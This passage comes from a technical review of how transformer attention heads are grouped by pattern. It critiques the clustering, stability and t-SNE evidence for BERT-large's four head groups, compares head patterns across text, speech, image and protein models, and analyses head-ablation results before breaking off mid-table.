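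A Gaussian mixture model gave similar results, although the paper reports no figures. This model represents each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud and gives each head a probability of belonging to each cloud. The clouds can be stretched, whereas k-means works best with round clusters. The similar results suggest that the grouping does not depend much on the choice of algorithm. They are little evidence that four is the right number of clusters, because a standard mixture model also needs that number in advance.

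Three or five clusters were also stable, but Guan and colleagues could not tell the patterns apart by eye. They therefore chose the final number of clusters using a plot and their own judgement. The method labels individual heads automatically, but people still decide how many labels there are.

Pomerants and colleagues used more formal criteria for their protein models and still ended up relying on judgement. They clustered only the heads that consistently mattered for recognising repeats, 149 in ESM-3 and 102 in a related model, ESM-C, and tried every $k$ from 2 to 10. The best possible $Q$ always falls as $k$ rises, reaching zero when every head has its own cluster, so they looked for an "elbow" where the improvement slows. Both models had one at $k = 3$. They also computed the silhouette score, which for a single head is

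$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the head is much closer to its own cluster, and a score near 0 means that it lies between two. In the example above, head A scores 0.67 and head C, which is more mixed, 0.53. The average silhouette was highest at $k = 3$ for ESM-3 but at $k = 2$ for ESM-C, where $k = 3$ came close. Pomerants and colleagues chose three for both, partly because two clusters tended to merge heads that attend at a fixed distance with heads that favour particular amino acids.

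They then tested whether the clusters' average features differed, and found significant differences for every feature. This is weak support for the clusters, because k-means separates the heads by those same features. If we draw 149 numbers from a single bell curve and split them at the median, the two halves have means about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A standard $t$-test gives a value of about 16, which is highly significant even though the data contain only one group.

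### What 96% stability means

Guan and colleagues also tested whether their clusters stay the same when the data changes. They fitted the clustering ten times, each time to a random half of the data, and used each fit to assign all the heads to clusters. They define cluster stability as the share of heads that fall in the same cluster in every fit. It was 95.98% for the pretrained BERT-large, and 96.26% (SQuAD), 95.98% (MRPC) and 94.37% (MNLI) for the fine-tuned models.

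None of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of heads (95.98% of 384 is 368.6), so they are presumably averages over several comparisons, which would be a milder test than agreement across all ten fits. It is also unclear whether "half of the data" means half of the heads or half of the input texts. If it means the texts, high stability is almost guaranteed, because a head's average over 500 texts is usually very close to its average over 1,000. Von Luxburg warns that if the samples differ too little, the algorithm returns the same answer whatever the structure of the data.

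Guan and colleagues took the test from von Luxburg's overview, which also explains why passing it does not show that separate clusters exist. One reason is that a wrong number of clusters can be stable. If there are three clusters, two of them close together and the third far away, the best solution with $k = 2$ always merges the close pair, so every large sample gives the same wrong answer. In theory, if k-means always found the best possible solution, it would become perfectly stable as the sample grew, for any $k$ with a single best solution. There is usually only one, because real data are rarely symmetrical enough to have two equally good solutions.

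Another reason is that data without any clusters can also give high scores. If 384 points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with $k = 2$ cuts the line near the middle, and fitting it to different random halves of the points moves the cut only slightly. A rough calculation gives about 98% agreement between two fits. With four clusters there are three cuts, each varying more between fits, and agreement drops to roughly 90%. Von Luxburg shows the same tendency for points scattered evenly over a square, where instability grows with $k$ even though the points have no clusters.

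The remedy is to compare the score with that of data known to have no clusters. One way to make such data is to shuffle each feature separately among the heads, which keeps each feature's range but breaks the connections between features. The distance feature would need care, since its shuffled numbers would no longer add up to one. Guan and colleagues report no such comparison, so we cannot tell whether 96% is impressive.

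The score still has some value. Von Luxburg explains that unstable clusters tend to have boundaries in crowded regions, where a small shift moves many points to the other side. She thinks that in practice stable clusters usually have boundaries in sparse regions, although there are counterexamples. She also considers jumps to an entirely different solution a better sign that $k$ is too large than small shifts of a boundary. Since 94–96% of BERT-large's heads kept their cluster, big jumps must have been rare, so the four groups are at least not an accident of one run.

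But the same reasoning casts doubt on the number four. If there were four well-separated clusters, then with $k = 5$ the algorithm would have to split one of them. It would often split different ones in different runs, so five clusters should have been unstable, unless one cluster was so large or spread out that it was always the best to split. Guan and colleagues found that five were stable too. That doesn't prove there are five, but it makes four look more like a convenient choice than a fact about BERT-large.

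### How t-SNE can exaggerate gaps

The other support for four groups is the t-SNE plot. For each pair of points with distance $d_{ij}$, t-SNE computes how likely $j$ is to be a neighbour of $i$:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{l \neq i} \exp(-d_{il}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm chooses the width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on a plane so that neighbour probabilities computed from the plotted distances match the original ones as closely as possible.

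*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance doesn't change the plot, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in t-SNE's similarity formula by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels out. Suppose that points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, giving every point a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score falls to 0.04, but t-SNE produces the same plots as before. For any clustered dataset, Bergam and colleagues can construct another with the same possible t-SNE plots and an average silhouette score as close to zero as they like. They did this with real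 measurements of single cells, and it is hard to tell from the plots which dataset is the original.

Small changes to the data can also change the plot a lot. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got very different plots. In another experiment, adding a single point to data with two clusters destroyed both clusters in the plot. Points far from all the others in the data often ended up inside a cluster in the plot.

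The theorem does not show that Guan and colleagues' plot is wrong, because its constructions can use almost as many dimensions as there are points. The 384 heads have only 21 numbers each, and so many points cannot all be nearly the same distance apart in so few dimensions. Earlier theoretical work also established that sufficiently well-separated clusters appear as clusters in t-SNE. We would therefore expect a plot like this if there were four separate groups, but the plot cannot rule out that the groups have no clear gaps between them. A silhouette score computed from the original 21 numbers would be better evidence, but Guan and colleagues do not report one.

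Some plotting methods are less prone to this problem. For example, Clark and colleagues plotted BERT-base's heads with multidimensional scaling, which is designed to make distances on the plane approximate the real ones. Even so, two dimensions can rarely preserve all the distances between 144 heads.

### Allowing a head several roles

Even stable clusters could misdescribe the heads, because k-means assigns a head with two behaviours to a single group. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) tested for each behaviour separately, so a head can have several roles or none. They pretrained BERT-base themselves and then fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks MRPC, QQP, SST-2 and QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question).

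For every role and every token, they defined a set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. They call this set a sieve:

- For the local role, the tokens up to about two places away, including the token itself.
- For the block role, the tokens of the same sentence.
- For the delimiter role, [CLS] and [SEP].
- For the syntactic role, the tokens grammatically related to the current one, such as the verb of a subject, as identified by parsing software.

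The sieve bias score compares a head's average attention to the sieve with its average attention to the whole input. For a token $t$ with sieve $S$, in an input of $L$ tokens,

$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{tj}}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_{tj}} = \frac{L}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} \alpha_{tj}$$

The second form follows because each row of an attention map adds up to one. Even attention gives a score of 1 for every role. For example, an input might have 40 tokens, three of them delimiters, and a head might give 60% of a token's attention to the delimiters and 30% to the five tokens of its local sieve. The delimiter score is then $(0.6/3)/(1/40) = 8$ and the local score is $(0.3/5)/(1/40) = 2.4$.

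Pande and colleagues computed one score per input for 1,000 inputs from each task. They did not simply average these, because the scores vary a lot and a few very high ones can inflate the average. Instead, they used a one-tailed test. The null hypothesis is that the head's mean score over all possible inputs is at most a threshold $\tau$, and the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar\beta - \tau}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

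where $\bar\beta$ is the sample mean, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of inputs. A head gets the role if the $p$-value is below 0.05, which requires a $z$ of more than about 1.64. With $\tau = 3$, $n = 1{,}000$ and a standard deviation of 4, a mean score of 3.4 gives $z = 3.2$ and the head gets the role. A mean of 3.1 gives $z = 0.8$, and it does not.

They chose a threshold of 3 because the mean of all the scores was about 2.8 and 3 is the next whole number. A score of 3 means that tokens inside the sieve get three times the average attention over all tokens, not three times the attention that tokens outside it get, as the paper says. In a 40-token input with a five-token sieve, a token inside gets 4.2 times as much attention as one outside at this score. Pande (2021), in *The Heads Hypothesis*, a blog post about the work, more accurately describes the score as a multiple of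 uniform attention.

The test changes very little, because only 1.8% of the $p$-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95. In all other cases, checking whether the average exceeds 3 would give the same answer, so the choice of threshold matters far more than the test. The test also doesn't stop a few high scores from raising a head's average enough to pass, because it only tests the mean. A head that scores 10 on a quarter of the inputs and 1 on the rest has a mean of 3.25 and passes ($p \approx 0.02$), even though it has no preference on three quarters of the inputs.

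Many heads have more than one role. On average over the four tasks, 73% of heads are delimiter heads, so most heads with any other role are likely to be delimiter heads too. Only 9% have no role. On average, 71% of syntactic heads are also local, with a range of 42% to 89% across tasks. When Pande and colleagues divided the roles more finely, for example by separating attention to earlier neighbours from attention to later ones, one head in a middle layer had eight of the nine roles on QNLI.

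Some of this overlap comes from the definitions. Because the delimiter sieve is so small, a head in a 40-token input can reach a score of 3 by giving it 22.5% of its attention, while the local role requires 37.5%. Many heads that Guan and colleagues would classify as diagonal also have stripes on special tokens, and could easily qualify as delimiter heads. The local and syntactic sieves also share many tokens, since grammatically related words are often close together, as Pande and colleagues point out. If a head attends only by position and divides its attention evenly among the five tokens of the local sieve, each of them gets a score of 8 in a 40-token input. If a word's only grammatical partner lies within two places 40% of the time, the head's average syntactic score is 3.2, enough for the syntactic role.

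The block results are harder to explain. If a head attends only within each token's own sentence, a token in a sentence of length $m$ has a score of $L/m$. The average over all tokens in a two-sentence input is then about 2, whatever the sentence lengths, so no head could reach 3. But Pande and colleagues report block heads on all three tasks with paired inputs. They may have combined the token scores differently. They may also have included in $L$ the padding that software adds to short inputs, which would raise the scores for every role and make 3 easier to reach. Either way, the exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding that roles overlap.

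### Partition, overlapping roles or a continuum

In larger and more recent models, heads that combine several operations seem to be the norm. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* divides the attention of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads among twelve operations and classifies one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. Grouping these heads by their largest operation would put 490 under distant content words and 214 under the previous token, for example, but the group labels would leave out most of what the heads do.

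Coarser categories make heads look purer. When *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* merges the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads become almost purely local and 159 mix two families. The other 674 combine local attention with attention to distant content and function words. This may explain why some studies find clear specialists and others find mixtures. A head that attends to both the previous token and the one eight places back counts as purely local unless the categories separate those two positions.

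A head that looks mixed on average may be switching between patterns from input to input. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* examined this by clustering each head's attention maps separately. In a code model with 3 billion parameters, most heads had only a few kinds of map. In a model with 7 billion, many heads had a wide variety, especially in later layers. The largest model, with 15 billion, had fewer such heads. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), describes a head in a four-layer model that serves several functions depending on context. Removing such a head disrupts all of its functions, so a drop in accuracy shows that the head matters but doesn't show which function was responsible.

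Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, propose replacing discrete head types with a continuous space. They object that the growing dictionary of named heads cannot show how heads are related or how one kind might develop into another. They would place each head using the singular vectors of its learned matrices, which are roughly the directions in a token's vector to which the head responds. Heads that respond to similar features would be close together, and a head could lie anywhere between two familiar types. However, a head's position describes what it responds to, which may not match the shape of its attention map. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) uses discrete types but similarly distinguishes a head's attention pattern from its function. It sorts heads by rule into sink, concentrated and dense types, but warns that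 these only summarise the heads' attention profiles and "should not be read as functional head labels".

On this evidence, a continuum describes heads best. It may have crowded regions, which would explain why k-means repeatedly finds similar groups, but nobody has shown that empty space separates the regions. Overlapping roles are a good compromise for deciding whether a head does a particular thing, if the threshold is sensible. A hard partition loses the most information, but it is still useful for some experiments. To remove a whole group and measure the damage, we need every head to be either in the group or out of it, and k-means provides a repeatable way to decide. Heads near a boundary could affect the outcome, so such experiments would be worth repeating with a different number of groups, or without the 4–6% of heads whose cluster is unstable.

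## The pattern groups found in language, speech, image and protein models

Guan and colleagues sorted the 384 heads of BERT-large into four groups and named them after the shapes they saw in the attention maps. The paper gives only percentages, but the head counts follow from them:

| Group | Printed share | Heads | Attention, compared with the other groups | Main layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.04% | 100 | Most to distant tokens, little to special tokens | Early |
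| Diagonal | 25.56% | 102 (see below) | Much to nearby tokens, a medium amount to special tokens | Almost all |
| Dense-and-vertical | 34.11% | 131 | Much to both distant and special tokens | Middle |
| Vertical | 13.28% | 51 | By far the most to special tokens | Late |

The printed shares of the four groups add up to only 98.99%. The diagonal group's 25.56% is probably a misprint for 26.56%, which is 102 of the 384 heads and brings the four groups to exactly 384. The printed figure would give 98.2 heads, which is not a whole number.

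These shares describe the model fine-tuned on SQuAD, although the paper mostly calls it BERT-large. The model's full name, given only in a footnote, also includes whole-word masking, a variant of BERT's pretraining that hides all the pieces of a word together. Guan and colleagues found a similar distribution in a pretrained model without fine-tuning, but some heads in the highest layers had changed group. Most vertical heads are in those layers, so their share is probably the least reliable for BERT-large in general.

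The groups only partly match the five classes that Kovaleva and colleagues had labelled by hand. The diagonal group covers two of those classes, because many of its heads also have a few vertical stripes. The block class has no matching group, because the distance feature does not record where sentences end. A head that attends within each sentence therefore looks like one that attends over a medium range, and k-means has to put it in one of the four groups. The vertical group may also combine heads with different targets, since the special token that BERT's heads attend to most changes with depth. The distance feature distinguishes these tokens, so clustering with more groups could separate such heads.

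### Large language models in 2026

Recent papers on large language models mostly sort heads by rule or by eye, often to make the models more efficient, and few of them report group sizes. Their results are still broadly similar to those for BERT. In Gemma-3-4B, Sok and colleagues found that uniform heads, their equivalent of dense ones, are concentrated in the lower layers, while a large majority of all heads are either first-token sinks or diagonal. *ART* (2026), which replaces some heads' attention to make a model's answers more factual, also reports dense attention mainly in the shallow layers and sparse attention in the deeper ones.

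*ART*, however, uses "dense" more broadly than Guan and colleagues, and divides dense attention into uniform, local and scattered. A local head would probably count as diagonal in BERT. *ART* also assigns the uniform and local labels by ranking the heads within each layer, so a head can be labeled "uniform" only because the other heads in its layer are less uniform.

"Diagonal" has changed meaning too. In BERT it mostly refers to attention to neighbouring tokens, but the diagonal heads that Sok and colleagues describe attend to the token itself. Sok and colleagues suspect that these heads are as redundant as sinks, because a head that attends only to the current token brings in nothing from the context. That is a good reason to doubt the head's value, but it doesn't prove redundancy, because the head still multiplies the token's vector by learned matrices and later layers could use the result.

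*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) also treats the two patterns as alternatives. Oversmoothing happens when repeated mixing makes tokens' vectors too alike. A head can avoid adding to it by attending to a sink or back to the token itself. The paper sorts heads from several pretrained models into sink heads, self-attention heads and heads that are neither, with a threshold of 0.5 for each of the first two types.

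None of BERT's four groups covers retrieval heads, which search the context for relevant material. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scores each head in two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for retrieval. It finds that a minority of heads handle long-range recall, while most rely on nearby tokens or sinks. The method therefore splits all heads into two sets, retrieval and local. Yang and colleagues also separate out retrieval heads, which they class as unpredictable. Their predictable types are re-access, sequential and seasonal. "Seasonal" is a term from time-series analysis for anything that recurs at regular intervals.

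Clustering with Guan and colleagues' features could easily group retrieval heads with dense ones. A retrieval head may put nearly all of a token's attention on a single word, but that word can be 20 places away in one text and 200 in the next. Its attention, averaged over many inputs, therefore looks spread over all distances. To repeat the BERT study on a current model, researchers would need to add a feature that measures concentration, such as entropy.

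*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* comes closer to a label-free comparison of many models. The project runs varied prompts through several language models, computes handcrafted features for every attention map, and reduces them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Each head becomes a cloud of points, and the distances between clouds determine each head's place on a map of all heads. This keeps the variation between prompts that Guan and colleagues averaged away. The project provides tools for browsing similar heads, but no list of groups with their sizes.

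Another approach is to find groups in a few heads and then look for them elsewhere. Pinier and colleagues used the average profiles of their odd-one-out and repeated-element clusters as fixed templates. They correlated these templates with every head in several models and used a cutoff of 0.50 to decide which heads belonged to each group. Because they don't refit the clusters, a group means the same thing in every model, but the templates can only find more heads of the two kinds already known.

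### Speech

Some attention patterns appear even in speech models, which have no words or special tokens. Yang, Liu and Lee trained three 12-layer models to fill in gaps in sound, one each for gaps of three, six and nine frames. All three models developed global, vertical and diagonal heads. The model trained on the shortest gaps had the most diagonal heads, and longer gaps led to more global ones, probably because the sound next to a short gap usually contains a lot of information about what is missing. Heads of each type were spread fairly evenly over the layers, unlike in BERT.

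Some of the diagonal heads have attention maps with square blocks along the diagonal, and the blocks seem to correspond to phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. To test this, Yang, Liu and Lee picked one such head from each model by eye. They measured how similar the rows of its attention map were and used an algorithm to extract boundaries from these similarities. They then compared the boundaries with the true ones in TIMIT, a collection of recordings with phoneme labels, allowing an error of 20 milliseconds. The heads scored between 78.2 and 80.0 on the R-value, a measure of segmentation quality with a maximum of 100, compared with 76.7 for standard acoustic features. The advantage is small and the heads were hand-picked, but the models were pretrained without phoneme labels.

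The model trained with three-frame gaps had the best score. Yang, Liu and Lee explain that such a gap usually falls within one phoneme, so the model learns to fill it from the rest of that phoneme. A nine-frame gap can hide the whole phoneme, so the model has to use frames further away.

The vertical stripes also fall on particular sounds. For every pair of phonemes, Yang, Liu and Lee compared the attention from one to the other with what the phonemes' frequencies would predict. One strongly vertical head attended more than predicted to silence, and another to "ch", "j", "s" and "sh". Other heads attended to such sounds less than predicted. In some heads, frames attended to other frames of the same phoneme. This would be hard to see from the shape of the map, because a phoneme's positions differ from recording to recording.

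Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Input-Independent Attention Weights Are Expressive Enough*, divided the maps of another speech model, which has six layers and 12 heads, into four types. They flattened each map of 500 × 500 weights into 250,000 numbers, reduced these to 900 with principal component analysis, and plotted the results with t-SNE. Two heads were diagonal and three were usually sparse. Wu and colleagues split the other seven, which had vertical stripes, into an increasing type, whose weights grow from left to right across the map, and a decreasing type, whose weights shrink.

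They then tried to build a model from these types. They gave it 12 attention maps that do not depend on the input: five diagonal maps (the main diagonal and four shifted from it by one or two places), one increasing map, one decreasing map, and five with small random weights. Pretraining could adjust the maps, but afterwards the model used the same 12 for every recording.

| Accuracy | Ordinary attention | Fixed maps, designed start | Fixed maps, random start |
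|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the speaker from a whole recording | 99.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Identifying the speaker from one frame | 98.2% | 98.6% | 88.7% |
| Identifying the phoneme (smaller classifier) | 64.6% | 61.6% | 58.2% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the set of shapes may be expressive enough because the maps changed little in pretraining, but this might only reflect training's tendency to settle near its starting point. The table is better evidence. The designed start beat the random one on all three tasks, so the shapes do capture something useful. Ordinary attention still led by three percentage points on phonemes, perhaps because it can adapt to the input and fixed maps cannot.

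### Images

Li and colleagues explored their t-SNE plot of vision-transformer heads by hand and listed 13 patterns of attention between patches. They describe each one as a combination of four basic shapes:

- **Diagonal**, in 11 of the patterns. A patch attends to itself, to the patch on its left or right, to the one above or below, or to several patches above or below. In one variant, patches on the left and right of a row attend to their mirror images.
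- **Horizontal**, in two of those 11. A patch attends to several patches in its own row.
- **Vertical**, in one pattern. Many patches attend to the same few, for example those showing a cat's face.
- **Block**, in one pattern. Patches in the same region attend to each other, such as those that make up the cat's body and face.

The many diagonals result from turning a grid into a sequence. The software numbers the 14 × 14 patches row by row, so the patch above is 14 places earlier, and a head that attends upwards produces a diagonal 14 cells from the main diagonal. Li and colleagues found four heads in the second layer that attend right, down, left and up, and four more in the third layer that do the same.

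Diagonal and horizontal patterns mostly occur in lower layers and stay the same whatever the image contains. Vertical and block patterns mostly occur in higher layers and move with the objects in the image. Li and colleagues examined four vision transformers and report consistent findings, but they do not count the heads with each pattern.

Patches at the edge of the image sometimes lack the neighbour that a head would attend to. In a head where each patch attends to the one below, for example, the bottom row attends to [CLS] instead. Li and colleagues think that this passes information row by row to [CLS]. But a token receives information from the tokens it attends to, so in this head the bottom row receives information from [CLS]. [CLS] seems more likely to be a default target for patches to which the head's function does not apply, like [SEP] in Clark and colleagues' account of BERT.

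Li and colleagues call their list of patterns exhaustive, but it has no dense pattern, and their 1% cutoff could hardly have revealed one. They also measured attention by distance and found that lower layers contain both local heads and heads that attend evenly at all distances, while higher layers contain only the even kind. This does not show that the heads in higher layers are dense. If all patches attend to a cat's face, some are close to it and others far away, so attention averaged over patches can be nearly even across distances although each patch's attention is concentrated.

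Książek and colleagues used spectral clustering to group the attention heads in two sizes of DINOv2, and the clusters mainly followed depth. In the smaller model, two clusters roughly separated the first eight layers from the last four. With four clusters, the distinctive late group shrank to the last two or three layers, and most of the new clusters came from splitting the early group. The larger model, which has 144 heads, had a similar structure.

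A few late heads did not fit this division. One head in the last layer of each model behaved more like heads from much earlier layers. An older method, RAPTOR, divides vision transformers into runs of consecutive layers, so it misses such exceptions. The head clusters depend only on the strongest attention from [CLS] to a patch, not on the shape of the attention map, so they are not pattern groups in the same sense as BERT's.

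### Proteins

Pomerants and colleagues clustered only the heads in one circuit in each of two protein models, ESM-C and ESM-3. A circuit is a small part of a model that can do a task nearly as well as the whole. The task was to fill in a hidden amino acid in a segment that occurs twice in the protein, with some differences between the copies. Pomerants and colleagues ranked the components by their estimated effect on the correct answer and added the highest-ranked ones until the circuit reached 85% of the full model's performance. They repeated this for five random samples of proteins and kept the heads that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. This left 102 of ESM-C's 648 heads and 149 of ESM-3's 1,152.

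K-means divided these heads into three groups. The last three rows of the table are averages for ESM-C:

| | Relative-position | Amino-acid-biased | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in ESM-C | 62 | 28 | 12 |
| Heads in ESM-3 | 99 | 43 | 7 |
| Typical shape | Diagonal at a fixed distance | Vertical stripes on certain amino acids | Two partial diagonals |
| Entropy (1 means even attention) | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
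| Change in attention when one copy changes | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Attention to the two end markers | 2% | 15% | 14% |

Induction heads attend from each amino acid in one copy of a repeated segment to the matching place in the other. The distance between the copies is constant, so the attention forms a diagonal line, but only where the copies are. Each copy attends to the other, so there are two such lines. Researchers had already found induction heads in language models, whereas the amino-acid-biased heads reflect the protein data. In ESM-3, 13 of the 43 amino-acid-biased heads also attend more sharply from repeated segments than from the rest of the protein, compared with only three of the 28 in ESM-C. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that ESM-3 may have learned this from its additional training on functional annotations, some of which mark known repeats.

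Relative-position heads occur throughout both models, while the other two groups are concentrated in the middle and later layers. In the published lists of heads, 35 of the 62 relative-position heads in ESM-C are in the second half of the layers, which is close to an even split, but most of those in ESM-3 are in the second half (81 of 99).

These numbers cover only the clustered heads. Relative-position heads make up 61% of the clustered heads in ESM-C, but the model's other 546 heads have no group. The selection also favours some patterns. For example, a head that always attends to an end marker would probably contribute little to the task and so would not enter the circuit. Protein models may therefore have heads like BERT's vertical heads, even though no such group appears.

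### Which shapes recur

| Shape | Text | Speech | Images | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Neighbouring tokens or the token itself | Neighbouring frames | The patch itself or patches at a fixed offset | Amino acids at a fixed offset |
| Vertical | Special tokens or the first token | Silence or certain phonemes | Important parts of the object | Certain amino acids |
| Dense | Mostly in early layers | Global heads in all layers | Not in Li and colleagues' list | No separate group |
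| Block | Sentences | Phonemes | Regions of the image | No separate group |

Diagonals are the most general shape because they only require the input to have an order. Some diagonals also require a two-dimensional image, as in attention to the patch above, or repetition, as in the partial diagonals of induction heads. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* found diagonals and vertical lines in code models too, along with square structures that recur at different sizes.

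Block patterns depend on the input having separate parts. If a BERT input contains one sentence instead of two, a head that attends evenly within each sentence attends evenly to the whole input, and its map is dense. The same head could therefore be in the block class on MNLI, which uses sentence pairs, and look dense on SST-2, which uses single sentences.

BERT's dense-and-vertical group depends more directly on special tokens, because Guan and colleagues' features count attention to those tokens separately. The speech models show that vertical patterns can also occur without special tokens. The stripe's target differs between models, and the head's likely function differs with it. A head with a stripe on [SEP] may have nothing to do, whereas one with a stripe on a cat's face picks out what the model needs to recognise. Vertical heads tend to occur in late layers in both BERT and a vision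 transformer, but neither this nor their shared name is a reason to expect them to be equally dispensable.

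## What happens to accuracy when a whole group is removed

Guan and colleagues tested their four groups by disabling one at a time and measuring how well BERT-large still answered SQuAD questions. They used the same fine-tuned model they had clustered and did not retrain it after disabling the heads. In one set of runs, they set all of a group's attention weights to zero. In another, they used uniform substitution, giving every token the same weight. The intact model answered 82.85% of the questions correctly. Losses in the table are in percentage points.

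| Group | Heads | Accuracy with zeros | Loss per head | Accuracy with equal weights | Loss per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 79.92 | 0.03 | 74.68 | 0.08 |
| Diagonal | 102 | 4.59 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Dense-and-vertical | 131 | 73.33 | 0.07 | 9.13 | 0.56 |
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42 | 0.03 | 53.17 | 0.58 |

The model is useless without its diagonal heads, whichever method disables them. Removing the vertical heads lowers accuracy by only 1.43 points, and Guan and colleagues call this group insignificant. However, the vertical group is half the size of the dense group, and accuracy falls by the same amount per head when either is removed. The ranking of these two groups therefore mostly reflects how many heads k-means happened to put in each.

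The diagonal figure is also difficult to interpret because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Removing 102 heads can therefore lower accuracy by at most 0.81 points per head, and the diagonal group is already close to that limit. Removing a quarter of these heads might have done nearly as much damage.

### Losses that do not add up

A loss per head would only describe individual heads if losses simply added up. Guan and colleagues also zeroed two pairs of groups, and in both cases the model lost more than the separate losses would predict:

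| Groups set to zero | Accuracy | Loss | Sum of the separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, dense | 75.31 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| Vertical, dense-and-vertical | 56.87 | 26.0 | 11.0 |

The accuracy lost by removing the vertical heads depends on which other heads are still there. The drop is 1.4 points in the intact model, 4.6 if the dense heads are already gone, and 16.5 if the dense-and-vertical heads are already gone.

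One possible explanation is that the vertical and dense-and-vertical groups can both do some job, and the model needs only one of them to do it. Another is that accuracy holds up until enough heads of any kind are removed, then falls quickly. To distinguish the two, we could remove the dense-and-vertical heads and then 51 heads from other groups. If accuracy fell as much as it does when the vertical heads are removed instead, there would be no reason to think vertical heads are a special backup. Under either explanation, the loss of 1.43 points measures only what vertical heads add to an otherwise intact model.

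### Why equal weights can hurt more than zeros

Uniform substitution lowered accuracy more than zeroing did in every group, and the difference was largest for the two groups with strong attention to special tokens. Zeroing the dense-and-vertical heads lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, while giving them equal attention weights lowered it by 73.7.

The likely reason is that many of these heads use [SEP] as a place to put attention they don't need, as Clark and colleagues suggested. This only works if attending to [SEP] adds little to the head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested whether it does. They wrote a head's output for token $i$ as

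$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the vector of token $j$ after the head's value matrix and the layer's output matrix have transformed it. A large weight $\alpha_{ij}$ has little effect if $f(x_j)$ is short. Kobayashi and colleagues measured both in BERT-base, using the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' study. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the vector was −0.69, so [SEP] tends to have short vectors where it gets a lot of attention. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for other tokens. As a result, [SEP] contributed little to the heads' outputs despite its large weights.

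Suppose, using invented numbers, that a head gives 90% of its attention to two [SEP] tokens whose transformed vectors have length 0.5, and 10% to 98 other tokens whose vectors have length 5. Its output has length at most $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.95$, so zeroing the head removes very little. If the head's attention weights are made equal instead, the other 98 tokens receive 98% of the attention. If their vectors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and the output has length about 0.5. If they all point the same way, the length is 4.9, and the head adds a large vector to every token where it used to add a small one. Real vectors lie somewhere between these extremes.

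Equal weights also make a head's output identical for every token. Fifty-one vertical heads that mostly had little effect before would each add the same average to every token, and later layers have not learned to ignore these averages. This is consistent with the very small gradients that Clark and colleagues found for attention to [SEP], because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to one weight at a time, while uniform substitution moves nearly all of a vertical head's attention to other tokens at once.

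The explanation is less certain for stripes on [CLS]. *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removed the part of each attention map that cancels out when multiplied by the value vectors and so has no effect on the output. This changed the weights of [SEP] and punctuation but not those of [CLS], whereas Kobayashi and colleagues had found small contributions from all three. Any vertical heads with stripes on [CLS] could therefore be doing more than placing attention where it has little effect.

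Dense heads give little attention to special tokens, so parked attention doesn't explain their results. Replacing their attention values with equal weights lowers accuracy by 8.2 points, more than twice the drop from removing the heads altogether. Guan and colleagues call these values "trivial" because the drop is less than ten points, but if the learned weights were already nearly equal, accuracy should barely have changed. The unevenness in their attention must therefore matter, even though their maps look flat.

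Equal weights are also a poor test of whether a head needs to adapt to its input. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention maps of several pretrained models with constant ones, using each head's average over many inputs. This preserves a head's usual shape, such as a diagonal or a stripe on [CLS]. Replacing every map lowered performance by an average of 8% relative to the original model, and by at most 20%. Replacing half of them usually caused no major loss. The tasks and models differ from Guan and colleagues', but the large contrast with their accuracy of 1.27% suggests that equal weights lower accuracy mainly by destroying a head's usual shape, rather than by making its attention constant.

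Depth may matter too. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) gave one BERT layer at a time uniform attention and tested how well its vectors predicted recordings of people's brain activity while they read. Most deep layers got worse, but shallow layers improved for contexts of up to 25 words. In BERT-large, dense heads are mostly early and vertical heads mostly late, so some of the difference between their results (8.2 and 29.7 points) could come from their position in the model. Kovaleva and colleagues found that uniform attention in all 12 heads of a layer could even raise BERT-base's score.

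### Attention within and between sentences

To find out what information the important groups carry, Guan and colleagues divided each attention map into attention within a sentence and attention between sentences, then removed one part at a time. The intact model's F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, is 89.68.

| Heads affected | Attention removed | Accuracy | F1 |
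|---|---|---|---|
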